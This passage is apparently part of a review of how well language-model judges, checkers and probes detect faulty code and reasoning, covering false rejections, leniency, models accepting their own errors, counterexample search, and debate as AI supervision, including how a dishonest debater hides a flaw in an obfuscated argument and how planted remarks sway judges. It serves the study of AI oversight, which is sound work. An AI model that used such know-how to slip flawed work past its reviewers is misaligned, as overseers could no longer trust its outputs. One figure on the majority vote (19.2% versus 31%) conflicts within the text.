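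Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If a model followed that order, writing the explanation can't have led it to see faults, so the request itself must have made the difference. The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a repair only if the answer is No, which may suggest that No is the expected answer.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations judges gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the judge claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early, and in 11.7% it misread the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The judges were mostly asserting violations that didn't exist, and requiring a conclusive counterexample would have ruled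 out those claims.

This also casts doubt on the near-perfect fault detection rates. A judge that rejects 73% of correct programs will reject many faulty ones without finding what is wrong with them. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's explanations named the right type of fault in only 59.1% of the faulty HumanEval programs that it rightly rejected. They described the right symptom in 98.2%, but the symptom is often just "incorrect output", which is true of most faulty programs. (GPT-4o itself did the matching, so these figures are approximate.)

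Running the programs exposed most of the false rejections. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a repair, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o had written. They overturned the rejection if the repair did no better than the original. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its false acceptances rose from zero to 1.8%. However, a judge in ordinary use wouldn't have the benchmark's tests, and those tests largely determine which programs count as correct.

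Some of the rejections may also have been defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's solution can follow one of several reasonable readings of the task, and a judge that reads the task differently will reject that solution.

### Judges that accept faulty work

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that judges erred in the opposite direction. They had language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts marked the feedback from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted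 everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

Jain and colleagues tried to correct this bias by combining the 14 judges' verdicts. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The improvement is modest, and it may be smaller on new data because they chose the threshold of four using the experts' labels.

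The majority vote caught 31% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had caught 25% independently of the others, the vote would have caught only about 7%, because four of the seven judges would have had to object to the same item. The judges must therefore tend to notice the same bad feedback. Some errors were evidently conspicuous, while most of the rest looked fine to nearly every judge, as one would expect if only some faulty items carry a visible sign.

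These judges read feedback rather than programs, so the contrast with Jin and Chen is less sharp. Accepting feedback usually means agreeing that a program has a certain fault, and all the students' programs were faulty. A model that is quick to judge code wrong would accept too much feedback and reject too many correct programs, so this tendency could contribute to both results.

Other judges, however, have accepted too much code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people and by the models themselves. They first discarded tasks with tests so weak that an empty or dummy function could pass. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, still accepted about half of the faulty functions.

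Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models also err more often by accepting faulty work than by rejecting correct work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Opus, Sonnet and Haiku each review 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites, at three settings for how much work the model does before it answers. All 90 changes had passed their benchmark's tests, but stricter tests or a close reading had shown that 55 were faulty. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected faulty changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%).

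With more effort, the reviewers accepted fewer faulty changes. Opus's false acceptance rate fell from 67% at the lowest effort setting to 45% at the highest, and Haiku's fell from 78% to 51%. Shen and colleagues had Opus and Sonnet, two of the three reviewer models, compare the reviewers' explanations with the known defects. According to these comparisons, which no person checked, most rejections of faulty changes correctly identified the defect that the stricter test checks for. The extra work came before the verdict and could include running tests, whereas Jin and Chen asked for extra text after the verdict. That may be why more effort exposed real faults here, while Jin and Chen's longer prompts mostly produced false alarms.

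Two features of the experiment favoured acceptance. The prompt told reviewers to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the written request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them was arguably reasonable.

The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference between these results and Jin and Chen's. Many of Jin and Chen's faulty programs were short functions with a deliberately inserted mistake. The faulty Django changes had already passed a round of tests, and the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment had finished checking their own work. These checks remove the faults that are easiest to find. Fault detection rates of 98% on one collection and 41% on another can therefore both be accurate, but neither applies to faults in general.

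### One judge, both leans

Even a single judge with a fixed prompt can lean both ways. Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-20b judge their own programs, and published how many programs passed the tests, how many the model accepted and its balanced accuracy. They didn't publish the correct acceptance rate $a$ or the fault detection rate $r$, but both follow from the published figures. If a share $p$ of the programs is correct, the share accepted is

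$$y = pa+(1-p)(1-r)$$

Balanced accuracy $B$ is the average of $a$ and $r$, so $r=2B-a$. Substituting this and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = y+(1-p)(2B-1)$$

For Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench, 40.2% of the programs passed and the model accepted 71.7% of them all. Its balanced accuracy was 58.3%. The correct acceptance rate is therefore 0.717 + 0.598 × 0.166 = 0.816, and the fault detection rate is 1.166 − 0.816 = 0.350. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

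| Programs judged | Qwen3-Coder: correct accepted | Qwen3-Coder: faulty rejected | gpt-oss-20b: correct accepted | gpt-oss-20b: faulty rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 80% | 69% | 50% | 76% |
| BigCodeBench | 82% | 35% | 55% | 68% |
| Newer LiveCodeBench problems, Python | 72% | 76% | 43% | 81% |
| The same problems, C++ | 53% | 74% | 40% | 75% |
| The same problems, Java | 49% | 80% | 51% | 80% |

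Qwen3-Coder looks lenient on BigCodeBench, where it accepted nearly two thirds of the faulty programs, but strict on the Java programs, where it rejected half of the correct ones. When only the language changed, from Python to Java, its acceptance of correct programs fell by 23 percentage points, while its detection of faulty ones rose by only four.

On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss accepted only 45% of its programs, although 80% had passed. The problem seems to be a threshold set too high rather than an inability to recognise correct programs, because a lower threshold would have accepted more of them. Both models had to answer in one word without reasoning, which made gpt-oss somewhat less accurate.

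Instructions can also move a judge's threshold, as the sceptical prompt did in the experiment on supercomputer programs. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges under six personas. A lenient persona, with instructions to give partial credit, led LLaMA-3.1-8B to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. A strict one led Phi-4-mini to doubt correct solutions when the model had room to reason at length. The best small judges hardly changed under any of the personas, so the effect of such instructions varies a lot between models.

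The length of the instructions also affects which way judges err. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale all had accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the rate of leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On one group of items, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so two judges with almost the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes.

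One experiment suggests that a claim of failure persuades judges more easily than a claim of success. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added remarks to the material saying that an AI agent had done its task well or badly, then counted how often a remark turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, negative remarks overturned 28% of correct acceptances, while positive remarks overturned only 5% of correct rejections. Negative remarks were also more effective on three of the other four datasets. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where negative remarks overturned 21% of correct acceptances and positive remarks overturned 36% of correct rejections.

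This result fits the logic of counterexamples, since one alleged violation would be enough to fail a piece of work, while general praise doesn't remove a defect that a judge has already found. But the judges were reacting to claims, and the negative ones were false, so the result is about what judges are ready to believe and doesn't show that they find real faults more easily.

### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

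Zhou and colleagues separately examined what affects how often judges accept correct answers and how often they catch wrong ones. They had 15 models solve problems and judge answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, but not programming. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each. On easier problems, judges accepted more of the correct answers but did not consistently catch more or fewer of the wrong ones.

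The judges' written reasoning suggests why. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so if its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms involved this kind of mistake.

A simple model shows that this habit can produce a gap by itself. Suppose a judge solves a share $q$ of the problems correctly and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. When both are wrong, they match with probability $m$. Then

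$$\text{correct acceptance}=q \qquad\qquad \text{fault detection}=1-(1-q)m$$

With $q=0.6$ and $m=0.2$, the judge accepts 60% of correct answers and catches 92% of wrong ones. If the problems get harder and $q$ falls to 0.3, it accepts only 30% of correct answers but still catches 86% of wrong ones. The judge can do this without any special ability to detect errors, because there are many ways to be wrong and two mistaken solutions seldom agree.

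The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how often judges caught wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Judges accepted most correct answers from both kinds of model, and slightly more from the strong ones.

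The simple model can't explain this leniency, because its fault detection rate is never lower than its correct acceptance rate on the same problems. Lenient judges must sometimes accept a convincing solution without working out their own answer, or let the solution influence the answer they work out.

Most programming tasks also have many correct solutions, so a judge that compares a program with the one it would have written may reject a good alternative. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related weakness by having 19 models write checkers, which are programs that automatically accept or reject solutions. The 222 tasks included repairing software and handling a bank customer's request. Every model's checkers did better on invalid solutions, rejecting 79 to 96% of them but accepting only 21 to 70% of the valid ones.

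One checker written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions to its task because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88 to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they were given. Part of the high rate of correct rejections for invalid solutions therefore comes from checkers that don't distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones.

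In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were both lenient as reviewers, but the checkers these models wrote erred towards strictness. The checkers accepted 68% and 70% of valid solutions, and rejected 86% and 83% of invalid ones. A checker applies every condition the model wrote, including mistaken ones, whereas a reviewer can overlook a doubtful detail. The tasks also differed, so the use of a checker may not be the only reason for the stricter verdicts.

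Judges can be more lenient on harder material. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Most of them leaned towards acceptance, and more so on the harder part of the benchmark. Overall, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. That ratio depends on how many of the tasks had failed, but most judges were also lenient when measured by their separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The typical mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success. A missing step may be easier to overlook than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

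### Accepting one's own errors

The chance $m$ that two wrong answers match should be highest when the same model writes the answer and judges it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six open models answered the questions and then judged the answers without being told who had written them. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

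To separate favouritism from general leniency, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six. They then adjusted for some judges accepting more answers than others and some models making more convincing mistakes. All six judges still accepted their own errors more readily, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A judge that would otherwise accept half of a set of wrong answers would accept about 70% of them at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

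Even when a model had to answer the question without seeing the wrong answer under review, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. So $m$ is nearly 0.8 for a judge's own errors on these questions, and comparing answers would miss most of those errors.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a similar bias toward Yes on trivia questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was less likely to answer Yes when judging answers it had not written, and better at recognising the wrong ones. However, the researchers supplied those wrong answers, and some were obviously unrelated to the question, so part of the improvement may come from errors that were easier to spot.

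A model isn't always lenient when it judges its own work. In the data from Campos and colleagues, gpt-oss judged only programs it had written, and it still rejected about half of the correct ones on LiveCodeBench. A model's own errors are harder for it to catch because it can make the same mistakes when judging, but a high threshold for saying Yes can offset the resulting leniency or even make the model too strict.

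A more specific check helped somewhat with the medical images. When a model's fresh answer differed from the one it had accepted, Jin and colleagues turned the difference into a question about one visible detail. The model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determined whether the accepted answer could stand. The check withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. It could not catch errors that the model repeated in its fresh answer, because the two answers then matched.

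## Whether every error leaves a sign that can be found

One violation is enough to prove a program faulty, but a checker still has to find it. Some errors are visible in the text of a solution, such as a sum that doesn't add up. Others show only when someone compares the solution with the question or runs the program on an input that triggers the error. A classifier that looks for errors visible in the text will catch the first kind and accept most of the second, so the share of faults it detects depends on how common each kind is.

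### Wrong plans carried out correctly

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how many errors show in written solutions to school mathematics problems. Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, answered the 1,319 test questions of the GSM8K benchmark with written working and got 27.8% right.

A detector then checked each solution for internal consistency. Software extracted every equation and tested whether it was true. The detector also checked whether the solution used the numbers in the question, whether it calculated the quantity the question asked for, and whether each step relied only on numbers from the question or an earlier step. Hegde trained the detector on labelled solutions to other questions, so that it combined these checks with the solution's wording into one score.

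The score had an AUROC of 0.741. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 473 of the 952 wrong solutions (49.7%) and accepted 300 of the 367 correct ones (81.7%). Many experiments on code report the reverse, with a higher rate for detecting faults than for accepting correct solutions.

The main reason is that only 32.9% of the wrong solutions contained a false equation. Some of the others had different visible defects, such as breaking off halfway. But in nearly half of the 1,068 wrong solutions that Hegde sorted by type, the model had chosen a wrong plan or misread the question, then calculated correctly. The detector flagged only 12% of the solutions with wrong plans, a smaller share than the 18.3% of correct solutions it flagged.

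In one of the questions, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Her daily income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars, but Llama wrote:

$$16\times 3=48,\quad 48-3=45,\quad 45-4=41,\quad 2\times 41=82$$

The solution wrongly multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, but the detector accepted it. All four equations are true, so checking the arithmetic does not reveal the mistake. The solution also uses every number in the question and ends with an amount of money.

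A program can be wrong even when no line of its code looks odd. If a task asks for the three largest numbers in a list, a program that returns the three smallest may still run without crashing. A checker that reads the code but not the task can't find this fault.

### The altered-question test

Hegde's second method tests a solution with evidence from outside it. It turns the solution into a formula, changes one number in the question and uses the formula to predict the new answer. The model then answers the altered question from scratch. A match supports the original solution and a mismatch refutes it, so the test doesn't require knowing the right answer to either question.

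Llama's solution to the egg question becomes "eggs laid times eggs eaten, minus eggs eaten, minus eggs baked, all times the price".

| Question | The formula predicts | Llama answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs laid raised from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both altered questions show that the solution is wrong. But Llama's new answers were also wrong, so the test exposed the error only because Llama didn't follow the same wrong plan again.

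Hegde could apply the test to 847 of the solutions. The test rejected 83.6% of the wrong ones, including 81.4% of those with a wrong plan or a misread question, which the first detector had mostly missed. But it also rejected 45.5% of the correct ones. Llama answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, so its answer was often wrong when the formula from a correct solution had predicted the right one.

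A match was stronger evidence than a mismatch. A match multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by 3.32, while a mismatch multiplied the odds that it was wrong by only 1.84. Two numbers seldom agree by accident, but they can differ either because the solution was wrong or because the model made a mistake on the altered question. A mismatch therefore suggests that the solution violates the specification but doesn't prove it, as a counterexample would.

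The test misses errors that a model repeats. If Llama had multiplied the eggs laid by the eggs eaten in the altered questions too, its answers would have matched the predictions and the test would have supported the wrong solution. Repeated errors like this led the test to support 16.4% of the wrong solutions.

Llama-2 is very weak by current standards, and Hegde separates the findings that should carry over to better models from those that may not. Checking a solution against itself can't detect an error in its plan, whichever model wrote it, and altering the question can still reveal such errors. The percentages, however, may be very different. A stronger model should answer more of the altered questions correctly, which would reduce false alarms. But if its remaining errors are more consistent than Llama's, the test will also miss more of them.

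### Inputs that break a program

Programs are easier to check than written solutions because a checker can run them. But, as with the Django changes, programs that have already passed some tests have few faults left that are easy to find. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied such plausible but wrong programs. One was supposed to report whether any two strings in a list had the same length, but it compared each string with itself.

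One study tested several models on equal numbers of correct and plausible wrong programs. GPT-3.5 and two open models classified about 60% correctly and tended to judge programs correct, while GPT-4 classified about 80% correctly and didn't show that tendency. When the models had to predict a wrong program's output, they often gave the output of a correct program instead. They seem to have processed the code as if it did what it was meant to do, which would make a model miss the fault even if it tried to trace the program step by step.

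Producing an input on which the program fails is harder. Suppose a program tries to pack the most valuable load into a bag by always taking the item worth the most per kilogram. This often works, but it fails if, for example, the bag holds 10 kilograms and the choices are one 6-kilogram item worth $66 and two 5-kilogram items worth $50 each. The program takes the 6-kilogram item, has no room for another, and ends with $66 instead of $100. Finding such a case requires a guess about what is wrong with the method.

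REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark by Sinha and colleagues, set models this task using incorrect programs from programming contests. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) reports that strong models found inputs that made the program fail in fewer than 9% of cases. Sinha and colleagues estimated that the best model could solve up to 48% of the same problems, but the comparison is rough because they inferred that figure from ratings instead of having the model solve the problems.

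Two experiments measured both abilities. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 faulty programs for 76 contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The researchers told 12 models that each program was faulty and asked for an input that would expose the fault and the correct output for it. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the contest's stricter ones. Their models had to supply only the input, could run code and had several attempts.

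| Model | Experiment | Faulty programs broken | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Bansal and colleagues | 79.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bansal and colleagues | 70.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bansal and colleagues | 68.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Bansal and colleagues | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | Shi and colleagues | 64.8% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | Shi and colleagues | 23.8% | 61.9% |

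These rates are far above REFUTE's 9%. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but the faults may also have been easier to expose, because every program in Bansal and colleagues' collection failed at least a tenth of the official tests.

The results still don't suggest that finding a violation is easy. On average, the 12 models Bansal and colleagues tested broke 61.3% of the programs and solved 63.1% of the problems, so exposing a fault was about as hard as writing a correct program. A model that solved more problems didn't always break more programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved many more problems than Claude Opus 4.6 but broke fewer programs. Most failures to break a program occurred because the model didn't find an input that revealed the fault. Once models had such an input, they rarely had trouble stating the right output.

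DeepSeek's results show how much the effort matters. When it couldn't reason before answering, it solved about three quarters as many problems as it did with reasoning, but found inputs that broke little more than a third as many programs. A probe or a judge that answers in one word has even less opportunity to work out an input that exposes an error.

Knowing where the fault is doesn't make exposing it easy either. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted bugs into code covered by existing tests in six real Java projects, and kept only bugs that made the test fail. They then removed the test, told coding agents the type and location of the bug, and gave them three attempts to write a new test that would expose it. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases, and the weakest did about 50 percentage points worse. Success fell as the chain of functions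 leading to the bug grew longer. Newer models would probably do better, but these agents missed bugs that a test had already exposed.

Searching for counterexamples does help when someone keeps the results. Shi and colleagues added the inputs their system found to the existing tests for 1,000 ordinary contest problems. The tests' fault detection rate rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while their correct acceptance rate stayed at about 96%.

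### Knowing that a flaw exists without locating it

In another part of their experiment, Bansal and colleagues didn't tell the models that the programs were faulty, so the models first had to decide whether they were. On average, the models called 71.4% of the programs faulty but backed up that verdict with a working test for only 49.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 80.4% and 48.0%. So models often reach the right verdict without being able to demonstrate the fault.

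A judge who rejects a flawed solution may have vaguely but correctly sensed that something is wrong, or may just be suspicious in general. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that few studies check whether the judge has identified the actual flaw. They argue that without this check, there is less reason to expect the judge to do well on new material.

The question matters most in research on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate relies on flaws being easier to point out than correctness is to verify. If one debater presents a long argument, the other picks a doubtful step and the two argue about that step alone. They keep narrowing the dispute in this way until the judge can settle it.

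*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem called obfuscated arguments. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

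Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests quickly show that it is a product of smaller numbers, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and argues that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to attack, here and each time the opponent split the range again, would be able to find the factors, which is a much harder problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different. They had more trouble telling honest and dishonest arguments apart in the physics debates.

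Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and a judge has time to check 20 at random. The chance of finding the flaw is 2%. If the judge accepts any argument in which the check finds no flaw, a false conclusion will almost always get through. If the judge rejects every argument of this length that an opponent doubts, a dishonest opponent can defeat a sound argument by claiming it has a flaw somewhere.

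In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that nobody has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each of them is. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

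Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than the prover. A dishonest prover therefore can't win on average, however well hidden the flaw is.

But an honest prover can now lose too. Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only

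$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

The prover would have to show that 99.9% is too low, which is nearly impossible for any single step. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For a change to a large program, this could mean supplying enough reliable tests that they are convincing together, even if the estimator doubts each one.

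The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. It therefore rejects faulty work reliably, without having to find any errors, but accepts only some correct work. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the definition. Nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) still lists obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

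### When a flag is worth acting on

A flag that comes without a demonstrated fault may be wrong, and acting on it can then do harm. Suppose a model tries again whenever a detector flags its answer, and the new answer replaces the old one. Hegde shows that the number of correct answers changes by

$$\Delta = N\big(\pi R-(1-\pi)D\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of flagged answers and $\pi$ is the detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. $R$ is the share of these wrong answers that the retry repairs, and $D$ is the share of the flagged correct answers that it damages. Retrying raises the number of correct answers only if

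$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}$$

Hegde's first detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying them corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong (74.6%), for a net gain of eight. At those rates, retries produce a net gain only if the detector's precision exceeds 0.746 / (0.123 + 0.746), or 85.9%, and its precision was 87.6%. Even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers from the same number of retries. Llama seldom had a mostly sound solution to fix, so a retry was usually a fresh attempt at a question it had just failed.

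The altered-question test catches more of the wrong solutions it can assess, but using it to trigger retries would probably have reduced the number of correct answers. Of the 606 solutions it refuted, 484 were wrong, a precision of 79.9%. At the same repair and damage rates, retries would have repaired about 60 answers and damaged about 91.

A model that is better at revising its work can use much less reliable flags. If it repairs 40% of the wrong answers and damages 10% of the correct ones, the break-even precision is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Suppose a detector flags 200 programs, of which only 50 are faulty. The retries repair 20 and damage 15, so they are still worthwhile if we ignore the resources they use.

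Whether the classifier's flags are worth acting on also depends on the base rate of faulty programs. In the earlier hypothetical test of 100 programs, three quarters were faulty and the classifier's precision was 92%. If only a tenth were faulty, its precision would be 31%. With Llama's repair and damage rates, acting on the flags would help in the first case and do harm in the second. With the better model's rates, it would help in both.

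A working counterexample doesn't guarantee a repair, though it should solve the problem of precision. When Bansal and colleagues asked models to fix programs that the models knew to be faulty, they fixed 47.6% without a test and 41.6% when they first wrote one themselves, partly because many of these tests missed the fault and misled them. Where the model's own test did expose the fault, models fixed 64.2% of the programs with that test and 63.9% without any. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* likewise reports that the results of trying to refute small models' programs didn't lead to more correct programs.

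## What it costs to check many properties at once

A specification usually covers several properties. A program may have to return the right output, cope with bad input, resist attackers, run fast enough and fit the project it belongs to. It is faulty if it lacks any one of the required properties. If someone checks the properties separately and the checks are fallible, each check is another chance to reject a correct program by mistake. This could explain why some judges catch most faulty programs but also reject many correct ones, a pattern that conclusive signs of faults can't explain.

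### Ten fallible checkers

Suppose ten checkers each look for one type of fault. Each catches 80% of the faults of its own type and raises a false alarm on 3% of the programs that don't have one. A program passes only if no checker objects. If the checkers err independently, the chance of accepting a correct program is

$$0.97^{10}\approx 0.74$$

and the chance of flagging a program with exactly one fault is

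$$1-0.2\times 0.97^{9}\approx 0.85$$

About five of those 85 percentage points come from luck, when the checker that should catch the fault misses it but another rejects the output by mistake. With 20 such checkers, the share of faulty outputs detected would rise to 89% and the share of correct outputs accepted would fall to 54%, even though the individual checkers would be no better or worse.

To bring the overall false alarm rate back to 3%, each checker could raise false alarms on only about 0.3% of programs, so it would need stronger evidence to flag a program. How many fewer faults the checkers would then catch depends on the distribution of their scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width for programs with and without the fault, each checker would catch 49% of the faults it looks for instead of 80%, and the ten together would flag 51% of the programs with one fault.

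Requiring two objections doesn't help either. It would clear 97% of the correct programs but flag only 20% of those with a single fault, because usually only one checker is looking for that fault. The minority veto that Jain and colleagues tried suited their judges better because they were all looking for the same faults.

Checking many properties at once leads to false alarms only if some of the checks are unreliable. A thousand sound tests take time to run, but a correct program passes all of them.

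### When errors coincide

Checkers rarely err independently. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing check $i$, the chance of passing all of them lies within these limits, whatever the dependence:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

The lower limit applies when no two checks fail the same program, and the upper limit when the failures overlap as much as possible. The ten checkers together accept between 70% and 97% of correct programs, and the 74% for independent errors is near the bottom of that range. If the checkers all reject the same few odd-looking programs, the acceptance rate stays close to 97%. The lower limit also shows that ten checkers with a false alarm rate of 0.3% each will together reject at most 3% of correct programs, even if their errors aren't independent.

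*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote working programs in 94.2% of attempts at 48 tasks and secure ones in 87.1%. Given those two rates, the share that both worked and were secure had to be between 81.3% and 87.1%, and it would have been 82.0% if the two properties were independent. The actual figure was 86.7%, so nearly every secure program also worked.

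A program with several faults gives the checkers several chances. If they have a 50% chance of catching each of three faults, independently, they flag the program with probability

$$1-0.5^3=0.875$$

If whatever hides one fault also hides the others, the figure could be as low as 50%. Correct programs get no similar benefit, because each additional property is another chance of a false alarm. This may partly explain why judges catch more of the errors made by weak models, whose solutions probably contain more mistakes each.

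### Code that works but isn't secure

Passing one check can be poor evidence about the others, and the clearest examples come from security. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) used the CWEval benchmark, which has separate tests for what a program does and for a particular security weakness. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 open-source project features that human programmers had first implemented insecurely. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into the 450 tasks of LSCBench, whose instructions described only what the software should do.

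| Model and tasks | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, the 48 tasks above | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, CWEval in Python | 88.0% | 56.0% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, CWEval in C | 61.7% | 33.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, LSCBench | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |

The low figures come from tasks in which people had already made security mistakes, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so they don't represent everyday programming. But they show that passing every functional test is weak evidence that a program is also secure. A checker that accepted only the GPT-5.6 Sol programs that passed LSCBench's functional tests would accept all of the programs that were both working and secure, but reject only about 14% of the rest.

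In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Kimi K3 rebuilt a component that imports data files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the program failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a function that lets the file's author choose which kinds of object the program creates. Zhao and colleagues describe a password check that returned the right answer, but too quickly in certain cases. An attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist, and a test of the output alone would never reveal this.

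Security tests alone are no better. Wu and colleagues point out that a program that does nothing passes all of theirs. A program can easily gain one property while losing another, so success has to be measured by how often programs have all the required properties at once.

Some of the programs were insecure because the request didn't ask for security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share of working programs fell by only 1.5 points. The same sentence raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint rate by only 1.1 points. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, and its joint rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When Claude had to identify the risks itself, the joint rate was 14.5% and the share of working programs dropped from 57% to 50%.

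### Code that maintainers would accept

The maintainers of a software project may reject a program that works and is secure because they find it hard to read or because it changes files it didn't need to touch. Such a program is faulty only if the specification covers these matters, so a maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than correctness in the usual sense.

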